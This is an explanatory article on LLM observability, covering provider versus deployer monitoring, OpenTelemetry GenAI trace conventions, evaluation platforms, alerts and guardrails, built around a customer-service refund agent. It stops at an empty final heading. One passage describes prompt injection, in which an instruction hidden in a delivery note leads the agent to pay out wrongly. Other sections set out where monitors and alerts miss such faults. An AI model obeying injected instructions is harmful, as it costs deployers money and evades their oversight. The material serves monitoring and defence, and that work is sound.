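# LLM observability tools and the division of monitoring between model providers and deployers

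## The companies involved and what each of them monitors

LLM observability is the practice of recording what a product built on a large language model (LLM) does while people use it, so that its operators can notice a failure or work out afterwards what happened. An LLM is a program that produces text in response to text. Most companies that want one in a product rent it over the internet from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of training their own. Monitoring is therefore split between companies that hold different records and look for different things.

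### The parties and the path of a request

The model provider is the company that trains a model and sells access to it, usually over an API (application programming interface), an address to which another company's software can send requests. The deployer is the company that builds a product on the model, and the end user is the person or organisation that uses the product. Sometimes a cloud host, such as Microsoft or Amazon Web Services, runs the provider's model on its own machines and answers the deployer's requests in the provider's place.

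The last party is the observability vendor, which sells software that deployers use to collect and search records of what their products did. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how companies keep such products running, compares 17 of these tools, including LangSmith and Langfuse, and notes that many others do similar things. Some of the tools are open source, so a deployer can run them on its own servers.

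Take a retailer whose website has a customer-service agent. An agent is a program in which the model's output determines what the software does next, and this one can read the order database and issue refunds. (The refund is a stock case: OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, lists refunds for a lost order among the tools a deployer might offer a model.) A customer has bought a kettle for $35 and a coffee machine for $240, in two separate orders. The kettle never arrives, and she writes to ask for her money back. Her message takes this path:

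1. The retailer's application receives the message and sends a request to the provider's API. The request contains the retailer's instructions to the model, the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes.
2. The provider runs the model. The output is a tool call: a structured request that the application run the order lookup for this customer.
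3. The retailer's code queries the database, finds two orders and sends both back to the API in a second request.
4. The model outputs another tool call, this time for a refund, with an order number. The retailer's code pays the money.
5. A third request carries the result of the refund to the model, which outputs a sentence for the customer. The application displays it.

The provider's computers never touch the retailer's money or its database. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only emits the request, and the deployer's code carries it out. All that reaches the model about such a tool is the description that the deployer wrote and the result that the deployer's code sent back. (Anthropic does run a few tools on its own servers, web search for instance, but it puts the vast majority of tool traffic in the deployer's hands.)

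How much the provider can learn about the refund therefore depends on how the retailer wrote its software. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model supply information the application already has. For example, if the customer has picked her order from a menu, the refund tool should take no inputs, and the retailer's code should add the order number. The provider then learns that a refund was requested, but not for which order.

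When a deployer uses a model through a cloud host, the model's provider may not receive any of the prompts or outputs. Microsoft states that prompts and outputs of the models it hosts this way, including OpenAI's, are not available to the companies that made the models. Microsoft instead does the checking that OpenAI does on its own API.

### Telemetry: what the retailer records

Telemetry is the data that running software emits about itself, and instrumentation is the code that makes an application emit it. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose conventions many of these tools follow. Its *Observability primer* divides telemetry into three forms. A log is a message with a timestamp, such as "refund issued, 14:02:11". A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as refunds per hour or the share of requests that fail. Teams commonly attach an alert to a metric, which notifies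 a person when the number leaves its normal range. A trace records one request's whole path through the system.

Traces matter most for agents. A trace consists of spans, and a span is one timed step with a name and some attributes, which are labelled facts such as the web address called or the status code returned. The first span, the root, covers the request from start to finish, and the other spans nest inside it. For the customer's message about the kettle, the retailer's trace might look like this (the timings are invented):

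| Span | Whose code runs | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customer message (root) | Retailer | 5.2 s | OK |
| Model call: output is an order lookup | Provider | 1.3 s | 200 |
| Tool call: look up orders, two found | Retailer | 0.1 s | 200 |
| Model call: output is a refund | Provider | 1.6 s | 200 |
| Tool call: refund $240, coffee machine | Retailer | 0.5 s | 200 |
| Model call: output is "Your refund is on its way" | Provider | 1.4 s | 200 |

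A session groups all the requests that belong to one conversation or one run of an agent. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong order and the customer writes back an hour later to ask about it. Her second message starts a new trace, so the first sign of the fault is in a different record from the fault itself, and the session links the two. The grouping is less tidy at the provider's end because, in the loop that Anthropic describes, each follow-up request includes the whole conversation again. One short chat therefore arrives as a series of requests that largely repeat each other.

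### Why a wrong refund registers as a success

The status column in the table holds the codes that web servers attach to their responses: 200 for success, 500 for a server failure, and 400 for a request the server can't understand. Conventional monitoring relies on these codes. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's 2016 book on running large services, recommends that a team able to measure only four things choose latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how close the service is to full). All four are normal for the coffee-machine refund. The request took five seconds, and every server correctly carried out the instruction it received.

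Some refund failures do appear as errors in the log. Wang and colleagues print the log of one, in which a program that checks refund policy labels a field "reason" while the refund service expects "refund_reason_code". The service therefore rejects the request with a 400, and an error line is logged. The customer gets no refund, but the retailer has a record that something broke and roughly where.

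Engineers knew about silent failures long before language models. Google counts an HTTP 200 response with the wrong content as an error and says that only an end-to-end test will catch it. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a webshop that is up 100% of the time but does not always add black shoes to the basket when a customer clicks on them. A test for this is easy to write, because a script can click the button and check the basket. An agent that handles refunds is harder to test, because the right refund depends on what the customer wrote, which of her parcels went missing and what the retailer's policy allows, so nobody can script the correct answer beforehand. A model can also produce different outputs from the same input, so an agent that passes a test today may fail it tomorrow.

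Two examples from Wang and colleagues show how ordinary these failures can look. In one, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, yet every tool call can return a success code. In the other, an expenses agent files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, and all spans are complete.

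In each case the evidence may well be in the trace. The customer's message mentions the kettle, and the refund call contains the coffee machine's order number. But someone must have stored both, and a person or a program must compare them. Paying people to read every conversation would cost about as much as paying them to answer it. Alerting staff to everything slightly odd does not work either. Google warns that people who get too many alerts start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones.

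### Application monitoring and abuse monitoring

The retailer does application monitoring, checking its own agent for errors, poor answers, cost and harm to customers to find out whether the product works. The provider or cloud host checks the same traffic for violations of its rules, whether by the retailer or by anyone who reaches the model through the retailer's website. This is called abuse monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, also puts the two under separate headings, one for whether a system works as intended and one for attacks and misuse.

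Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* forbids customers to use the company's AI services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Read literally, that might cover a retailer that loses $240 to its own chatbot, but Microsoft's monitoring is narrower. Microsoft describes a system that looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach, and a polite conversation about a kettle contains none. Microsoft also doesn't have the retailer's delivery records, so a reviewer who read the whole conversation would know only what the retailer's software had sent about the missing parcel.

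The retailer can also miss misuse that the provider is better placed to detect. Suppose a user coaxes the same agent into drafting phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. The retailer's dashboard would show a long session with quick answers and no errors. The retailer could look for such misuse, but it can search only its own users' conversations, and someone who spreads the work across twenty shops' chatbots leaves little evidence in any one of them. The provider cannot rely on its customers to police misuse, because a customer may be the one breaking the rules.

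Some faults belong under both headings. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that the agent will read, such as a delivery note, and the agent follows it and refunds an order that had arrived intact. Wang and colleagues class this as a security problem and note that it can happen without the agent malfunctioning. The retailer sees a product that pays out money wrongly, while the provider sees a stranger two companies away misusing its model, so each could reasonably assume that the problem is the other's to handle.

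Providers can tell deployers very little about what their monitoring finds. In May 2026, a Microsoft customer asked on the company's support forum about an HTTP 403 error (a refused request) that came with a message about unusual behaviour (Le, 2026). A moderator replied that the platform's abuse detection had deliberately and temporarily blocked the account's resource, and that there was no outage or bug. The customer had learned of the block through an error code and had to ask what it meant, though this single thread is not evidence of how often this happens.

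### Detection lag

These arrangements work only if their records reach someone who can stop the system in time. Detection lag is the time between a harmful act and its discovery by a party able to stop it. The first person to notice the wrong refund will probably be the customer, who received $240 when she expected $35, but she cannot switch off the refund tool and has little incentive to complain. The lag continues until the retailer finds out. If a database change made the agent mix up orders, and the retailer discovers this only when its accounts department closes the month, the agent could have been repeating the mistake for a month.

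Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates late from early discovery. They built 32 small tasks, including refunds, and ran each three times. They planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs, such as having the agent pick the wrong one of two orders or skip the policy check. Every order update left a permanent audit entry, so the agent could later correct an order's status but could not erase the record of having changed the wrong order. The researchers scored separately whether the final state was correct and whether the run had avoided unsafe operations.

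With no intervention, 25% of runs ended in the correct state and 50% were safe. When the agent was told of every failure after the run and could repair it, 99% of runs ended in the correct state, but only 50% were safe because the failures in the other half were discovered too late. When a monitor followed the run and interrupted it at the first clear anomaly, 87.5% were safe. In the remaining failures, the harmful action had become irreversible before the monitor's next check.

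The monitor in this experiment caught all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean runs. Nobody should expect the same results in a live product, where faults do not come from a list the researchers drew up. The result about timing is more reliable because it follows from the audit entry, which no repair can remove. A monitor for a refund agent may have only about a second, between the model's output and the payment, to catch a fault in time.

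Several kinds of evidence help show how often companies meet that standard. Specifications and product documents show what a tool can record and what a company says it checks, but not whether a particular retailer has turned recording on. In experiments, researchers know where the faults are and can count how many a monitor misses, but they choose the tasks themselves. Traffic studies examine real use, but only the part that somebody logged. Surveys collect what practitioners say about their own habits. Case reports give the most direct evidence, since a good one states when the act happened, when it was discovered and who shut the system down. However, they exist only for failures that somebody noticed and was willing to publish.

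## What the OpenTelemetry conventions record about a model call

A developer can attach any label to a span. Suppose the retailer wants to know how many tokens each model call uses. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers charge by the token. The retailer's engineers could record the count under `tokens`, `size` or `llm.usage.total_tokens`, and all three would be valid telemetry. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, lists of agreed names and meanings for the facts in a trace. Its older conventions cover areas such as web requests and database queries. A newer set covers generative AI, and most of its names begin with `gen_ai`.

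Shared names matter because a mismatch is easy to overlook. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026), Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns that when a dashboard queries one name and the data arrives under another, it shows zeros instead of an error. A retailer that changed its instrumentation library could see its reported token use drop to zero overnight, with no sign that the calls were still going out. Shared names also let a company change its monitoring vendor without rewriting the code that produces its traces.

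### The span for a model call

In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, every attribute has a requirement level. These are the main ones for a model call:

| Level | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation; provider name |
| Required under a condition | Conversation id and requested model, when available; type of error, if the call failed |
| Recommended | Response id; name of the model that answered; finish reasons; input and output token counts; settings such as the maximum output length; server address |
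| Opt-in | System instructions; input messages; output messages; tool definitions |

The finish reason records why the model stopped writing. It is `stop` for a natural end, `length` for an output that hit its limit, and `tool_calls` for a request to run a tool. The response id identifies a single output.

The conventions record the requested model and the model that answered in separate attributes because the two can differ. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a walkthrough by a database company, gives the example of an application that requests `gpt-4o` and receives a response from `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. If the refund agent started picking the wrong orders, an engineer could check whether the model that answered had changed at the same time.

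OpenTelemetry classes the model call as a client span, so the caller records it. The span's duration includes the request's travel time, and every attribute comes from something the retailer's software sent, received or already had.

Agents and tools have their own spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` operation, with attributes for the agent's name, id and version. The span is marked `INTERNAL` if the agent runs inside the retailer's own program and `CLIENT` if it is a remote service. A tool call becomes an `execute_tool` span. Application code often runs tools directly, and an off-the-shelf library may not record those calls, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add the spans by hand. The retailer's trace will include the refund itself only if its framework or someone on its staff has added a span for it.

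### The refund agent's trace

The tree below shows how the retailer's software would record the kettle conversation under the conventions with text capture off. The values are invented, but the `gen_ai` names are real. The tree omits the operation, provider and conversation attributes from later model calls because they are the same as in the first.

```
invoke_agent refund-agent                     5.2 s   INTERNAL
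│   gen_ai.operation.name = invoke_agent
│   gen_ai.provider.name = openai
│   gen_ai.conversation.id = conv_7f3
│
├── chat example-model                        1.3 s   CLIENT
│     gen_ai.operation.name = chat
│     gen_ai.provider.name = openai
│     gen_ai.conversation.id = conv_7f3
│     gen_ai.response.id = chatcmpl-101
│     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
│     gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 812
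│     gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 24
│
├── execute_tool look_up_orders               0.1 s   INTERNAL
│     gen_ai.operation.name = execute_tool
│     gen_ai.tool.name = look_up_orders
│
├── chat example-model                        1.6 s   CLIENT
│     gen_ai.response.id = chatcmpl-102
│     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
│     gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 906
│     gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 31
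│
├── execute_tool refund_order                 0.5 s   INTERNAL
│     gen_ai.operation.name = execute_tool
│     gen_ai.tool.name = refund_order
│
└── chat example-model                        1.4 s   CLIENT
      gen_ai.response.id = chatcmpl-103
      gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]
      gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 952
      gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 9
```

An engineer can see from this that the model asked for a tool twice and then wrote an ordinary reply. The input grows from call to call because each request repeats the conversation so far. The 906 input tokens consist of the previous 812, the model's 24, and about 70 for the result of the order lookup.

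But the tree doesn't contain what was in those 70 tokens. The kettle, the coffee machine, the $35 and the $240 don't appear anywhere in it. If the agent had refunded the right order, the tree would look the same apart from the ids, the timings and perhaps a token or two. The conventions put the order number that the agent chose in `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and the two orders it chose between in `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, but both attributes are opt-in.

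### Why the text is missing by default

OpenTelemetry advises libraries not to capture instructions, user messages or model outputs unless the developer switches this on. It gives three reasons: storing large amounts of text is expensive, privacy regulation may apply, and a company may want different people to have access to operational data and to customers' data. At the retailer, for example, an engineer investigating slow requests needs the timings but not what customers wrote about their orders, addresses and bank cards. Tool definitions are also off by default, because they can be very long.

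Developers have three options for the text of a model call. They can leave it out, which is the default. They can put it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable where volumes are manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules, for example in testing. Or they can keep it in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this last option for live products with sensitive data or heavy traffic, although it lists a common format for the reference as future work. Greptime, which includes its own database among the stores it suggests, claims without giving figures that most teams end up with separate storage in production.

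A company that has turned on message capture may still hold less than it expects. Libraries may let users filter or shorten messages. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money, but under the OpenTelemetry conventions, the code that saves message text should run whether or not the trace is in the sample. A company could therefore have the text of a conversation but no trace recording what the agent did during it.

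Leaving content capture off by default protects customers but makes later investigations harder, because capture cannot be turned on retroactively. If the accounts department finds the $240 refund when it closes the books, the payment system will have the order number and the amount, and the chat software may have the customer's message. But the exact result the lookup returned that afternoon may be gone, along with the version of the instructions the model was working from. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the database returned a muddled result or the model misread a clear one.

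A company can also choose to record only some of the details. A developer who writes the refund span by hand can include the order number and amount but leave out everything the customer wrote. A simple program could then compare each refund with the delivery records and flag any refund for a parcel that had arrived. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the AI software vendor TrueFoundry, advises companies to decide, before turning capture on, where it may run, what to filter out, how long to keep the text and who may read it.

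### When the conversation id is missing and the provider name is wrong

The tree above has a conversation id on every model call. Real traces often won't, because under the OpenTelemetry conventions, libraries should fill in `gen_ai.conversation.id` only when they have it readily available. A library has it if the agent framework manages the conversation history, or if the provider's API stores the conversation under an identifier. If the retailer instead keeps each chat in its own database and sends the whole chat with every request, the library that records the API call receives a list of messages with no identifier. The retailer's developers may add one through a hook, but the conventions don't require them to.

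If they don't, someone has to match the customer's follow-up message to her first one by account number or by time. (Anthropic has a similar problem linking requests into sessions at its end.)

OpenTelemetry requires instrumentation libraries to set `gen_ai.provider.name` to the best of their knowledge, but warns that the actual provider may be a different company. This can happen because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so developers can reach them with OpenAI's client library. A retailer might point that library at a proxy server that forwards each request to whichever model is cheapest that day. The span could then still read `openai` even though another company's model handled the request.

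Software uses the provider name attribute mainly to determine which provider-specific fields to expect, so OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* fixes the value at `openai` on every span that follows them. The model names and server address can help identify the actual provider, though a library behind a proxy may have only the proxy's address. An engineer who relies on the provider name alone may report a fault to a company that never received the request.

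### Metrics and evaluation scores

The conventions also define metrics, and the two main ones for a deployer are the duration of each operation and the number of tokens it used. A team can break both down by model, provider and type of operation. According to Greptime, a library should report the billed number of tokens when the provider gives both a used and a billed figure, and report nothing when it can't get a count efficiently. Missing token data may therefore mean that the tokens weren't counted.

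Token use would climb if an agent got stuck in a loop, but an agent that issues the wrong refund uses about as many tokens as one that issues the right refund. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* also includes metrics for the server that runs the model, such as request duration. A company that runs its own model can record these metrics. When the model runs on a provider's server, the deployer can only measure its calls from outside that server.

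The conventions record output quality in a separate event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which holds the score from an automated evaluator. An automated evaluator is a program, often another language model, that scores a product's outputs. In Greptime's example, an evaluator that checks relevance returns a score of 0.85 and the label "relevant". OpenTelemetry standardizes only how the score is recorded, so the deployer must choose an evaluator, decide what it should check and run it.

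An evaluator that checks relevance could well give the refund agent a high score for "Your refund is on its way", because that is a relevant answer to someone who has asked for a refund. An evaluator that compared the order number with the customer's message might catch the error, but only if it ran while the application still had both in memory or if the retailer had turned on capture.

### How a trace passes from one service to another

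A refund may involve several programs, each of which records its own spans. To link these spans into one trace, the programs pass along trace context in a format defined by the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body. When the agent calls the payments service, it attaches a short piece of text called `traceparent`, which contains the identifiers of the trace and the calling span. The payments service reads it and records its own span as a child of the calling span. Both programs send their spans to the same store, which puts the tree together.

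Agents increasingly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. According to Greptime, the agent and the MCP server at first produced separate traces, with nothing to link them. OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP that give each call a client span on the agent's side and a server span on the tool's side. If the payments team ran the refund tool on an MCP server, the retailer would get the server span nested inside the client span, with the tool's name and an id for the MCP session.

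The two sides also have to look for the context in the same place. Without a shared rule, one program might write `traceparent` while the other looked for `otel.traceparent`, according to the Agent Client Protocol project, which develops a related standard. The Model Context Protocol project has set such a rule in a final proposal, which puts the context in a request field called `_meta`, under unprefixed names such as `traceparent`. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, a guide to the project's Ruby library, says that the library passes these values through unchanged, but the developer has to connect them to a tracing system.

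The trace stops at the provider's servers. In Greptime's sample traces, the MCP call has a server span beneath it, while the model call has nothing beneath it. The retailer's software may well send a `traceparent` with its request, but the conventions for model calls cover only what the caller records, not whether the provider reads that value or returns any spans. Both companies do have the response id, so the retailer can quote `chatcmpl-102` to the provider's support staff, who may be able to find the request in their own records. People at both companies have to do this by hand.

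The situation is not much better with other companies' agents. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at IBM in which several agents pass tasks to one another over Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced in 2025. Five of the agents record their model and tool calls with software based on OpenTelemetry, but each writes to its own log. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. The researchers note that engineers could follow a request directly if the agents passed trace context over the protocol.

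One team owned all of those agents and could at least open every log. If the retailer's agent asked a courier company's agent where the kettle was, the retailer would have a client span with the time and status of that call. Even if the courier's software accepted the trace context, its spans would go to the courier's own store, and the retailer would see them only if the courier shared them.

### Abuse verdicts and hidden reasoning

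OpenTelemetry's attributes for a model call include no field for a provider's abuse verdict, so an instrumentation library has no standard place to record a warning, a risk score or a decision to review the account, even if the provider sent one.

Two general fields can record the effects of a verdict. `error.type` holds the returned error code, such as the 403 that Microsoft's customer reported on the support forum. The other field holds the finish reason, and the list of reasons in OpenTelemetry's Python code includes `content_filter`, for an output that a filter stopped. Neither field can hold an explanation. If a provider's monitor flags a conversation but lets it continue, the retailer's span will look like any other.

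Hidden reasoning is text that a model writes before it answers, and that the provider withholds or only summarises. OpenTelemetry's Python code has a type for reasoning, defined as reasoning "received from the model". The retailer can record a summary if the provider returns one, but if the provider returns nothing, the field stays empty.

The conventions have an attribute for the number of reasoning tokens. If the model used 600 of them before it picked the coffee machine, the retailer could see the count and would pay for all 600, but could not read them.

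Boyu Wang states that agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. Greptime writes that they "crack open" the black box of an agent's reasoning, but its example contains only a list of steps: a model call, a web search, and another model call. A list of steps is still useful, since it shows that the agent looked up the two orders before it paid, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose the wrong one.

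### From a working group to a separate repository

When developers first wanted to trace model calls, in 2023 and early 2024, they had no common names for the data they recorded, so projects such as OpenLLMetry and OpenInference each invented their own. OpenTelemetry formed a working group for generative AI in April 2024, and companies that sell tracing software took part. Traceloop's *GenAI Semantic Conventions*, the documentation for OpenLLMetry, describes the company as leading the group.

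Groves recalls that the mid-2024 versions of the conventions did not cover tools, agents or evaluations, and that by early 2025 no large instrumentation library had fully adopted the conventions. He considers version 1.37, from mid-2025, the turning point. Until then, libraries recorded each message in a conversation as a separate event, which made long chats hard to search. Version 1.37 replaced those events with three attributes, for instructions, inputs and outputs, and renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Later versions added the evaluation event (1.38), MCP (1.39) and the count of reasoning tokens (1.41).

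In May 2026 OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for the generative AI and MCP conventions so they could develop at their own pace. Version 1.42 of the main conventions moved the definitions there, and OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* has replaced the old page. Some tools show the old names as deprecated, but only because the definitions moved.

OpenTelemetry labels the conventions "Development", which means that names and structures may still change. According to Boyu Wang, the new repository still had that label and had no official release as of August 21, 2026. It is unclear whether there has been a release since. Some trade coverage treats the conventions as settled. Business Tech Navigator, for instance, presents them as production-grade in 2026 and lists `gen_ai.system` among their attributes, although OpenTelemetry had dropped that name several versions earlier.

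Because the conventions are unfinished, the format of a company's records depends on which libraries it uses and how they are configured. OpenTelemetry told libraries that already followed version 1.36 or earlier not to change what they emit by default, so that existing dashboards would keep working. Developers have to set an option to get the newer attributes. According to Groves, even OpenTelemetry's own Python libraries still produced the older format unless that option was set. He also found a popular framework that sends every number as text, a library that records tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of as separate spans, and in-house code that ranged from perfect to "wildly off". These are one engineer's judgements, and he calls his ranking personal, but anyone can check them by looking at the raw spans, as he recommends.

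A retailer that set the option in the spring would have traces in two formats from the same year. To find every call to one provider, an engineer would need to search both `gen_ai.system` and `gen_ai.provider.name`. Searching only one would miss some of the calls without producing an error message.

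## What tracing and evaluation platforms do with the records

Once a company's traces reach an observability platform, staff can search them, score them and set alerts on them. Better-known products include Langfuse, LangSmith (from LangChain), Arize Phoenix, Braintrust, Datadog's LLM Observability, and Weave (from Weights & Biases). Langfuse is the easiest to follow from end to end because it publishes its source code and describes its storage in detail. Its documentation, like that of the other vendors, describes the features available to customers but not how many customers use them or how well they work.

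### Collecting traces in the application or at a gateway

The retailer can instrument its own application to record each step as a span and send the spans to the platform. Langfuse's tracing works this way and, according to Langfuse's *LLM API connections*, needs no access to the model API.

The alternative is a gateway, a server that receives all of a company's model calls and forwards them to the provider. Langfuse's *What is an AI gateway?* lists the usual reasons to install one, such as a fallback when a provider is down, spending limits for each team, and a single place to keep provider keys. Once a developer changes a web address and a key, the gateway can also record every call, even from an application that nobody instrumented. LangChain says LangSmith's gateway, which is in beta, also produces a trace for each request that fails or that it blocks.

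For the refund agent, a gateway that kept the full text of each model call would record the customer's message, both orders and the order number the model chose. Langfuse therefore slightly overstates the problem when it warns that gateway logs stop at the request boundary and can't show an agent's tool calls. The gateway would still miss anything the retailer's software did without reporting it in the text sent to the model, such as retrying a database query or skipping a policy check. A retailer with only a gateway can therefore see roughly as much of its agent's activity as the model provider can.

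Instrumentation fills that gap only where someone has added it. A gateway can also miss requests, because an application with its own provider key can bypass it. Langfuse suggests using both and passing the same user and session identifiers through each.

### Storage and search

Langfuse runs as two programs, one that accepts incoming events and one that processes them from a queue. According to Langfuse, raw events go into file storage, while traces and scores go into ClickHouse, a database built for fast analysis of large tables. A retailer can run all of this on its own servers, even without an internet connection. But if its automated evaluators use an outside provider's language model, its customers' text goes to a model company a second time. To avoid this, the retailer must run the evaluating model itself.

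New data usually appears quickly, but Langfuse's *OpenTelemetry (OTEL) for LLM Observability* warns that spans sent directly from OpenTelemetry can take up to ten minutes to appear unless the sender adds a particular header.

How developers label the data determines what staff can search for. For example, an engineer looking for every refund on a particular order may not be able to filter by order number. If a developer recorded the number with a standard OpenTelemetry library but without Langfuse's prefix, Langfuse puts it in a catch-all field that staff can't filter directly. User and session identifiers need to be on every span (the record of a single step), because Langfuse increasingly filters individual steps. Langfuse recommends copying the identifiers to each span with an OpenTelemetry feature called baggage, but baggage also travels with outgoing requests to other companies. A retailer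 that put a customer's email address in baggage could end up sending the address to its courier.

Langfuse's guide also has an example filter that forwards only spans with `gen_ai.system` set to `openai`. OpenTelemetry has since replaced that attribute name, so a retailer that copied the filter and then switched to the new names would forward no model calls.

### Scoring a sample of live traffic

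In Langfuse, an evaluator defines how to score a step, and a rule selects which steps to score using filters and a sampling rate. According to Langfuse's *Evaluate Production Traffic*, an evaluator can be a language model with written criteria or a short program for fixed checks, such as whether a required field is present. LangChain's LangSmith also offers filters and a sampling rate, plus a weekly spending limit.

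Companies sample because scoring costs money. Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge* puts the cost of a typical evaluation at $0.01 to $0.10. If the retailer handles 1,000 conversations a day, running one evaluator on all of them would cost $10 to $100 a day, compared with $0.50 to $5 for a 5% sample.

Langfuse's evaluators for live traffic receive only one step of a trace at a time. Langfuse used to offer evaluators that ran on whole traces, but scheduled them to stop on its cloud service on November 16, 2026. Langfuse says single-step evaluators finish in seconds instead of minutes.

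Whether an evaluator can catch the $240 refund therefore depends on where the retailer points it:

- The root span typically holds the customer's complaint and the reply "Your refund is on its way", which fit together perfectly well.
- The refund tool's span can hold the order number and the amount, but nothing about a kettle.
- The model call that requested the refund can hold the customer's message, both orders and the model's choice.

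All of this works only if the retailer has turned on text capture. The retailer can test an evaluator on past conversations before using it, but the test will reveal a badly placed evaluator only if one of those conversations contains a wrong refund.

Platforms also have review queues, where staff read and label a share of the traces. The retailer can compare these labels with the evaluator's scores. Langfuse says that strong language models agree with human evaluators 80–90% of the time on many measures of quality. But agreement is a poor guide to an evaluator's accuracy when failures are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 ends in a wrong refund, an evaluator that approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time. Human review of a random sample also finds rare failures slowly, since someone who read 50 conversations a day would find a wrong refund about once every 20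 days.

### How many wrong refunds it takes to get one alert

Suppose the retailer scores 5% of its runs, the example rate in an older version of the Langfuse documentation, and its evaluator catches 80% of the bad runs that it scores. The 80% is an assumption, and a generous one for a badly placed evaluator. Each bad run then has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 chance of detection. If runs are independent, the chance of detecting at least one of *n* bad runs is 1 − 0.96ⁿ. At $205 overpaid per wrong refund, the figures are:

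| Wrong refunds | Chance of at least one detection | Total overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $205 |
| 10 | 34% | $2,050 |
| 17 | 50% | $3,485 |
| 74 | 95% | $15,170 |

On average, the first wrong refund to be detected is the 25th. At one wrong refund a day, that takes 25 days, little better than waiting for the accounts department to close the month.

False alarms make this worse. If the evaluator also flags 2% of good runs, it will raise about one false alarm in the 50 runs it scores each day, or 25 for every real detection. Staff may well stop reading the alerts before a real one arrives.

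The retailer can detect wrong refunds much more reliably for the same money by scoring every conversation that involves a refund. If one conversation in 20 does, there are 50 a day, and scoring them all costs as much as scoring 5% of all conversations. The chance of detecting a single wrong refund would then be 80%, and the chance of detecting at least one of two would be 96%.

Adding a second evaluator may help less than expected. According to Langfuse's *Changelog*, evaluators have been able to run on the same sample of steps since August 2026, which makes their scores comparable but leaves the same 95% of runs unscored. Cheaper evaluators could remove the need to sample. In September and October 2026, Langfuse added support for "decision models", which answer fixed questions, such as yes-or-no questions. Langfuse says one of them costs a fraction of what a language model judge costs.

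The formula also assumes that the evaluator's misses are random, but an evaluator that receives only the complaint and the reply will miss every wrong refund of this kind.

### Turning scores into alerts

The table is based on the assumption that every failed score reaches a person. In Langfuse, someone has to set up an alert for this by choosing a metric, a threshold and a lookback period, such as an hour or a day. An alert on an average can easily miss a rare fault. If the retailer scores 50 runs a day and sets an alert for a daily pass rate below 95%, the alert fires only when at least three runs fail on the same day.

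The retailer could instead count failed scores and set the alert to fire when the count reaches one. According to Langfuse's *Alerts*, an alert by default sends one notification when it first fires and no more while the condition lasts, so a second wrong refund soon after the first would produce no new message. Langfuse also treats missing data as zero by default, so if the evaluator broke, the failure count would stay at zero, as it would on a day with no wrong refunds.

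Braintrust's alerts can also be delayed, because it checks logs in batches. After sending a notification, it suppresses the alert for at least five minutes and doesn't later report the matches from that period. Each LangSmith alert covers one project and can go to Slack, a web address, or PagerDuty, a service that pages the engineer on call. The choice of channel can matter more than the speed of the software, since a Slack message sent on Friday evening may go unread until Monday.

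Alerts are also fairly new in some of these products. Langfuse (2026) announced alerts in June 2026, at first only for its cloud service.

### Checks that can stop the refund

An evaluator that takes a few seconds and then feeds an hourly alert is too slow to stop a wrong refund, but it can help explain the mistake or prevent the next one.

To stop the refund, the application has to wait for a check, called a guardrail, before issuing it. LangWatch, another vendor, distinguishes guardrails, which block or change a response, from monitors, which only measure and alert. It describes running guardrails before the user's message reaches the model and before the model's answer reaches the user. The refund happens between these two checks. The customer's message and the final answer are both harmless, and the second check runs only after the money has been sent.

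The retailer therefore needs a check between the model's tool call and the code that carries it out. LangSmith's Tool Gateway is in the right place if the refund tool runs on an MCP server, because LangChain says it applies a company's policies to agents' tool calls. But the retailer doesn't need a platform for this, because the refund function itself could check the delivery records before it pays.

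Langfuse leaves live blocking to outside libraries such as LLM Guard and NeMo Guardrails, and uses its own tools to assess afterwards how well they worked. Its gateway, which is in public beta, has no guardrails yet. Langfuse's *LLM Security & Guardrails* lists problems the libraries look for, such as prompt injections, personal data and toxic language. Checks for these problems would not catch a refund request with the wrong order number.

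Unlike alerts, blocking checks also make customers wait and can mistakenly refuse legitimate requests. A guardrail that wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate refunds would turn those customers away, whereas a monitor that wrongly flagged the same 2% would only waste some staff time.

Some vendors advertise tools that block actions on a large scale. Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, says its agent product can apply guardrails to actions in real time across 100% of traffic. That figure describes how much traffic is checked, and a product that checks every refund could still approve one it should have blocked.

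### How the six platforms compare

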